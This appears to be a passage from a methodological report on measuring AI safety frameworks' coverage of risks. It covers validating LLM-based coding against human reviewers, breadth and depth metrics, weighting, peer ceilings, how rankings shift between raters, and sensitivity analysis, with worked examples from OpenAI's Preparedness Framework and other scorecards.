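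Getting the same answer from one model several times is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A model that credited every document with covering governance failure would score 100% for consistency, even if some of the documents didn't cover it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of consistency in which eight models classified ten reports of AI incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

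In the same test, four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed with the human reviewers less than chance would predict on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The test used only ten incidents, too few for a precise estimate, but it shows that models from different companies can all do badly on the same category.

### What a human-coded validation set must contain

The incident study then revised the prompt for the EU categories. With the new prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the "human baseline" on all five of the study's classification schemes. However, the team developed and tested the prompt on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others. The team plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

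The baseline was also lenient. It measured how often two reviewers agreed, whereas the models' scores measured agreement with the answers the reviewers settled on after discussion. If the reviewers agree on 70% of cases and settle each of the others by adopting one reviewer's answer, they will match the final answers 85% of the time on average. A model that matches 75% would beat the 70% baseline but do worse than the average reviewer.

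For a study of safety frameworks, a good validation set would have:

- safety frameworks, and not only laws or incident reports
- codes from at least two people who haven't seen the model's answers, with their agreement reported as kappa or alpha
- both covered and uncovered examples of each risk
- near misses, such as a section on board oversight for governance failure, or OpenAI's explanation of why it stopped tracking persuasion
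- documents that nobody used to write or revise the prompt

The set has to be fairly large for each risk. Even if a model makes no false positives on 30 documents that don't cover the risk, its actual false-positive rate could be almost 10%. Twelve current frameworks aren't enough, so the team would also need older versions and compliance documents. Successive versions share a lot of text, though, so ten versions of one policy provide much less evidence than ten separate policies. Stelling and colleagues' published scores may also have been in a model's training data, in which case the model could do better on those frameworks than on new ones.

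It is tempting to check only the cells that the model marked as covered, because there are few of them and each has a quotation. This reveals false positives but no omissions. A better method is to check random samples of both marked and unmarked cells, then weight the results by how common each kind is. In the example with 1,000 documents, people would confirm about 51.4% of the marked ones and find that about 0.6% of the unmarked ones also cover the risk:

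$$0.185 \times 0.514 + 0.815 \times 0.006 \approx 10\%$$

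## Turning codes into a headline coverage figure

To turn a coverage matrix into a single number, the analyst has to decide which codes count as coverage, how much weight to give each risk and how to combine results across companies. These decisions can change the number even when everyone agrees on the codes.

### Breadth, average depth and depth among covered risks

Suppose an analyst reads one framework against $N$ risks and gives risk $i$ a score $s_i$ from 0 to $M$. If any score above 0 counts as coverage and the framework covers $k$ risks, then

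$$\text{breadth} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{average depth} = \frac{\sum s_i}{N M}, \qquad \text{depth among covered risks} = \frac{\sum s_i}{k M}$$

Both depth formulas have the same sum on top, because risks that score 0 add nothing to it. With equal weights, average depth is therefore the product of the other two:

$$\frac{k}{N} \times \frac{\sum s_i}{k M} = \frac{\sum s_i}{N M}$$

Take two invented frameworks, Dogwood and Elm, scored from 0 to 3 on 24 risks.

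| Framework | Scores | Breadth | Depth among covered risks | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Four 3s, twenty 0s | 16.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Elm | Twelve 1s, twelve 0s | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Dogwood gets the highest depth score on four risks and doesn't address the rest. Elm mentions half the risks on the list but does little about any of them. The two documents look equally good on average depth alone, so a study should also report breadth, the share of listed risks that each document mentions.

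The product rule fails if a risk needs a higher score to count as covered. With a minimum of 2, Elm's breadth is 0%, but its twelve 1s still give it an average depth of 16.7%. The analyst can either set every score below the minimum to zero before averaging or not multiply the figures.

Averaging depth also treats the steps on the scale as equally large, so three bare mentions count as much as one full treatment. If a bare mention earns 10% of full marks, as on SaferAI's scale, Elm's average depth falls to 5% and Dogwood's stays at 16.7%. Breadth doesn't depend on this assumption. The number of risks at each score is therefore usually more informative than the average.

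### One framework, several percentages

The codes that Coggins and colleagues gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 support at least four coverage figures.

| What counts as coverage | Covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The framework demands evaluation of the risk | 0 of 24 subdomains | 0% |
| It requests at least some evaluation | 3 of 24 subdomains | 12.5% |
| It requests at least some evaluation or research | 6 of 24 subdomains | 25% |
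| It requests some evaluation anywhere in the domain | 3 of 7 domains | 43% |

Readers can learn little about OpenAI from the 0% figure, because no voluntary document could be coded as "demands" under the paper's reading of that code. The 43% figure overstates coverage because a whole domain counts as covered if the framework requests evaluation for just one of its subdomains. The three domains counted as covered contain fifteen subdomains, and the framework requests no evaluation for twelve of them.

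A shorter list changes the figure much more. The Future of Life Institute compares the four risks specified in the EU's code of practice with the risks in each company's framework. The table below shows OpenAI's framework coded against those four risks in two ways. Strict coding counts a risk as covered only if OpenAI tracks all of it, while lenient coding counts it if OpenAI tracks any part.

| EU specified risk | OpenAI's treatment | Strict | Lenient |
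|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracks biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological are a research category | No | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Tracks it | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Tracks AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy is a research category | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Neither tracked nor a research category | No | No |
| **Coverage** | | **25%** | **75%** |

Both readings are defensible. The lenient one treats self-improvement as a form of loss of control, as SaferAI's list does, and an analyst who rejected that match would get 50%. Giving half marks for partial coverage would also produce 50%. With only four rows, each borderline decision moves the result by 12.5 or 25 percentage points. Reporting "one to three of four" would therefore be better than reporting a percentage, which makes the measurement look more precise than it is.

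The choice of minimum score matters just as much for a large matrix. In the analysis of 21 AI policies and laws that scored risks from 0 to 3, adding up the cells for the eight broad domains from the top score down gives three possible headlines:

- 42% of the cells contain at least a mention of the risk
- 12% contain specific provisions
- 2% contain provisions backed by enforcement

A campaigner could truthfully write that 98% of the cells lack enforcement, and a lobbyist that 42% of them acknowledge the risk.

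These shares imply an average score of 0.56 out of 3, or 18.7%, which is the product of 42% breadth and 44% depth among covered cells. The published average, calculated from the 609 cells for narrower risks, is 0.64, or 21.3%. Rounding may explain the difference. Some published scores for whole domains are averages such as 0.3, which would round to zero even though the policy must mention something in the domain to average 0.3. If such scores were rounded to zero, 42% is too low.

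### Choosing weights

If some risks matter more than others, the analyst can give risk $i$ a weight $w_i$. With $c_i$ equal to 1 for a covered risk and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{weighted breadth} = \frac{\sum w_i c_i}{\sum w_i}$$

Equal weights are a choice too. Counting each of the 24 MIT subdomains equally gives OpenAI's framework 12.5%, but this lets a domain with six subdomains count twice as much as a domain with three. If each of the seven domains counts equally instead, and its weight is shared among its subdomains, coverage falls:

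$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 9.5\%$$

Someone mainly worried about catastrophes might count two subdomains, "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", five times as much as the others. OpenAI's framework requests some evaluation of both, so its coverage becomes $11/32$, or 34%.

Weighting by severity is reasonable in principle, because the 24 subdomains are unlikely to be equally dangerous. But if a framework covers at least one risk and omits at least one, the choice of weights can move its coverage figure almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. An analyst should therefore choose the weights before seeing the codes, and publish the unweighted figure too.

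The weights in a scored assessment can determine which company ranks first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) weighted its four groups of criteria equally, which put Anthropic (34%) just ahead of OpenAI (33%). OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic's largest lead was in governance (49% to 35%). Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Excluding governance would be sensible in a study of how companies analyse risk, but odd in a study of company accountability.

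### Combining the companies

The twelve totals in the SaferAI study can produce at least four industry figures.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the companies' scores | 19% |
| Median of the companies' scores | 18% |
| Score of the best company | 34% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% |

The mean and median are close here because no company is far ahead of the rest. In general, the median is better for describing a typical framework, since one outstanding document can't raise it much. The mean changes whenever any company's score changes, so it is more useful for tracking the industry as a whole. Both depend on how the analyst treats companies that promised a framework but never published one.

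Stelling and colleagues call the last figure the "peer ceiling". For each criterion $j$, they take the highest score $s_{ij}$ that any company $i$ achieved, then combine these using the usual weights, which add up to 1:

$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_j w_j \max_i s_{ij}$$

The ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment on every point. The governance ceiling of 75%, for example, includes a management risk committee from G42, an advisory group from OpenAI and a board-level committee from Naver. Anthropic had the highest governance score of any real company, at 49%.

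The peer ceiling is the average of the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. Averaging each company's scores first and then taking the highest average gives the top company's total instead. The SaferAI paper seems to use both figures as the ceiling, since it gives the overall ceiling as 51% in some places and 54% in others, and the ceiling for analysing and evaluating risks as both 28% and 39%.

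The second discrepancy explains the first. The ceilings for identifying risks, treating them and governance are 47%, 54% and 75%, so

$$\frac{47 + 28 + 54 + 75}{4} = 51\%, \qquad \frac{47 + 39 + 54 + 75}{4} \approx 54\%$$

The criterion scores in the paper's appendix support the 39% figure. The best scores for setting a risk tolerance combine to 23%, and those for putting it into practice combine to 48%. Weighted at 35% and 65%, these give 39%. The lower figure of 28% is also OpenAI's score for this group, the highest of any company, so that score was probably entered in the wrong column.

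Correcting the error doubles the gap between the median and the ceiling for risk analysis, from 11 points to 22. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, but nobody has yet developed good methods for some of the analysis. The corrected gap somewhat weakens this explanation, since companies could improve more just by copying one another than the 28% figure implied.

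At least one company has already published each commitment in a peer ceiling, but this is weaker evidence that any one company could adopt them all. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a practice may not transfer from one company to another. A small developer, for example, may not need Amazon's three pages of security measures.

The ceiling is also biased upwards by coding errors. Suppose all twelve frameworks deserve 25% on some criterion, and a coder has one chance in ten of scoring each of them a level too high. The chance that at least one gets an inflated score, and raises the ceiling, is

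$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

Scores that are too low don't cancel this out, because only the highest score on each criterion counts toward the ceiling. Adding more companies makes the problem worse. Before publishing a ceiling, someone should recheck the top score on every criterion, especially where only one company achieved it.

In a study of breadth, the equivalent of the peer ceiling is the share of risks that at least one company covers. The remaining risks may be the most valuable result, because no framework covers them. The SaferAI scores contain a few such gaps. For instance, no company expressed its acceptable risk as probability multiplied by severity, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

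### Why rankings change

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's safety index ranked xAI fourth with a grade average of 1.17, Z.ai fifth with 1.12 and Meta sixth with 1.10. Seven months later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh.

A ranking shows only the order of the companies, so a company can climb because others fell. In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Meta's average rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and xAI 0.65. Letter grades can also mislead near their boundaries. OpenAI's average slipped only from 2.31 to 2.28, but its grade fell from C-plus to C.

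Rankings also change with the organisation doing the rating. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Meta 15 points behind. Google DeepMind also scored well ahead of Meta in the summer safety index, at 2.01 to 1.32.

SaferAI's ranking depends on small differences in weighting. Google DeepMind scored 75% for covering the risks in the literature and Meta scored 25%, but that criterion carries only 5% of the total, so Google DeepMind gained 2.5 points over Meta. Risk modelling, which covers how explicitly a framework describes the ways disasters might happen, carries 10%. Meta scored 41% on it and Google DeepMind scored 13%, which gave Meta a 2.8-point advantage. Meta therefore comes out slightly ahead on the two criteria combined, although a reader interested in coverage would put Google DeepMind first.

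Meta's lead over Google DeepMind across the four main groups comes from governance. If governance is left out, the two companies tie at about 23%. If risk treatment counts for 40% and the other three groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind leads by about 22% to 21%.

Other comparisons are much safer. OpenAI scored higher than both Meta and Google DeepMind in all four groups, so no weighting of those groups could put either company ahead of OpenAI. Checking for this takes only a minute and should come before any argument about the right weights.

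Some people who publish scores are wary of them. AI Lab Watch's author wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that they didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, the author replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That seems fair, but readers who remember only the number won't know about the author's doubts.

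### What ESG ratings show about disagreement

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Agencies often give the same company very different ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the disagreement to three sources. Berg (2022), in *ESG Measurement and Impact*, puts each of them as a question:

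| Source | Question | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How do the raters measure each attribute? | 56% |
| Scope | Which attributes do they include? | 38% |
| Weight | How do they combine the indicators? | 6% |

Berg and colleagues used data from six agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. They first sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories so they could tell whether two agencies disagreed about a company's water use or one of them had never looked at it.

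The same questions help with Meta and Google DeepMind. Scope is clearly part of the explanation, since AI Lab Watch gave credit for research and other practices outside the frameworks. Weighting probably contributes too, since a small change in weights reverses SaferAI's order. To find out how much is due to measurement, someone would have to compare the two scorecards' scores on the items they share.

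Matching criteria by title wouldn't be enough, because the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI read the passage on Meta's expert workshops in much the same way but credited it under different criteria. The Future of Life Institute credits the workshops under unknown risks, where SaferAI gives Meta 0%. SaferAI credits them under monitoring for novel risks after release, where it gives Meta 63%, the highest score of any company.

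The ESG percentages shouldn't be applied to coverage studies. The lists used for safety frameworks range from four risks to 24, so scope could easily matter more. The shares can also depend on how an analyst calculates them, as OpenAI's framework shows. If a risk counts only when the framework provides for evaluating all of it, coverage is 0% on the MIT list, because all three evaluated subdomains are partial matches. Counting partial matches raises coverage to 12.5%. On the EU list, the figures are 25% and 75%.

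Suppose one analyst reports 0% and another reports 75%. Changing the list first and then the rule for partial matches attributes 25 points to the list and 50 to the rule. In the opposite order, the rule accounts for 12.5 points and the list for 62.5. Neither order is more correct, so a reasonable solution is to average them:

$$\text{list} = \frac{25 + 62.5}{2} \approx 44 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{rule} = \frac{50 + 12.5}{2} \approx 31 \text{ points}$$

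Here the choice of risk list affects the coverage figure more than the coding rule does, although the rule also has a large effect. The two effects are hard to separate because a lenient rule raises the figure far more on a list of four broad risks than on one of 24 narrower risks.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", meaning that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. A coder who trusts Anthropic, for example, might read an ambiguous sentence in its framework generously and the same sentence in xAI's strictly. Hiding the company's name won't help much, because the coder will probably recognise the document. Coding one risk across all the frameworks before moving to the next should help more, since it puts similar sentences from different companies side by side.

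### Rerunning the figure

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision, recalculates the coverage figure under every combination and reports how much it varies. For example, three lists, three minimum codes, two rules for partial matches and two readings of a doubtful passage make 36 combinations. A spreadsheet can calculate these in seconds if the coders recorded partial and doubtful matches separately.

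The table gives twelve results for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| A risk counts if the framework requests | MIT, 24 subdomains | MIT, without governance failure | MIT, 7 domains | EU, 4 risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of all of it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Evaluation of any part | 12.5% | 8.3% | 43% | 75% |
| Evaluation or research on any part | 25% | 20.8% | 43% | 75% |

The column without governance failure still counts all 24 subdomains but gives no credit for that doubtful match. The table has no row for "demands evaluation" because every voluntary document would necessarily fail that rule, so it isn't a defensible way to compare them.

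Most of the range from 0% to 75% comes from asking different questions, so it doesn't show that the method is worthless. "How many kinds of AI risk does OpenAI plan to evaluate?" and "Does OpenAI deal with the EU's four risks?" have different answers, and averaging them would make no sense. The choice of list and the minimum level of treatment define the question, so a study should pick them to suit its purpose and report any alternatives as separate results.

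The doubt about governance failure, by contrast, concerns how to read one passage, and it remains even after the question is specified. It puts the share of the 24 subdomains with at least some evaluation between 8.3% and 12.5%, and this range should appear beside the headline figure. Coding errors in one or two subdomains would widen the range, so it should also account for cells on which the coders still disagree.

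The choice of documents can also change the coverage figure, so it needs the same treatment. Coding OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework together with the Preparedness Framework would add harmful manipulation, which the newer document names without setting a threshold. Coverage of the EU's four risks would then reach 100% if a mention were enough, but manipulation would remain uncovered if a threshold were required.

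Some conclusions hold under every rule in the table. For example, OpenAI's framework always covers less than half of the MIT list and never covers harmful manipulation. Such findings are much harder to dispute than a single percentage, though less striking.

For rankings, the analyst can count how often one company beats another across the combinations. If Google DeepMind came ahead of Meta in 20 of 36 combinations, it would be best to call them tied. The count isn't a probability, because some combinations are more sensible than others, and an analyst can raise a company's count by adding several versions of a rule that favours it.

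### What to report with a headline figure

A reader should be able to find the following next to the number, or at most one click away:

- the count behind the percentage, such as 3 of 24
- the name, version and date of each document
- the name and edition of the risk list, and any rows the analyst merged, split or removed
- the lowest code that counts as coverage, in words, and the rule for partial matches
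- the weights, together with the unweighted result
- for an industry figure, the method of combining companies and the treatment of companies without a framework
- how well independent coders agreed on which risks were covered
- the range that remains when doubtful codes go either way
- the full matrix, with the quotations behind the codes

The matrix is the most important item, because it lets readers who prefer different weights or a stricter minimum recalculate the figure. Most of the other items fit into a sentence or two. For OpenAI, the headline could be: "Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) provides for evaluating at least part of 3 of the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, or 2 if a doubtful match to governance failure is excluded."
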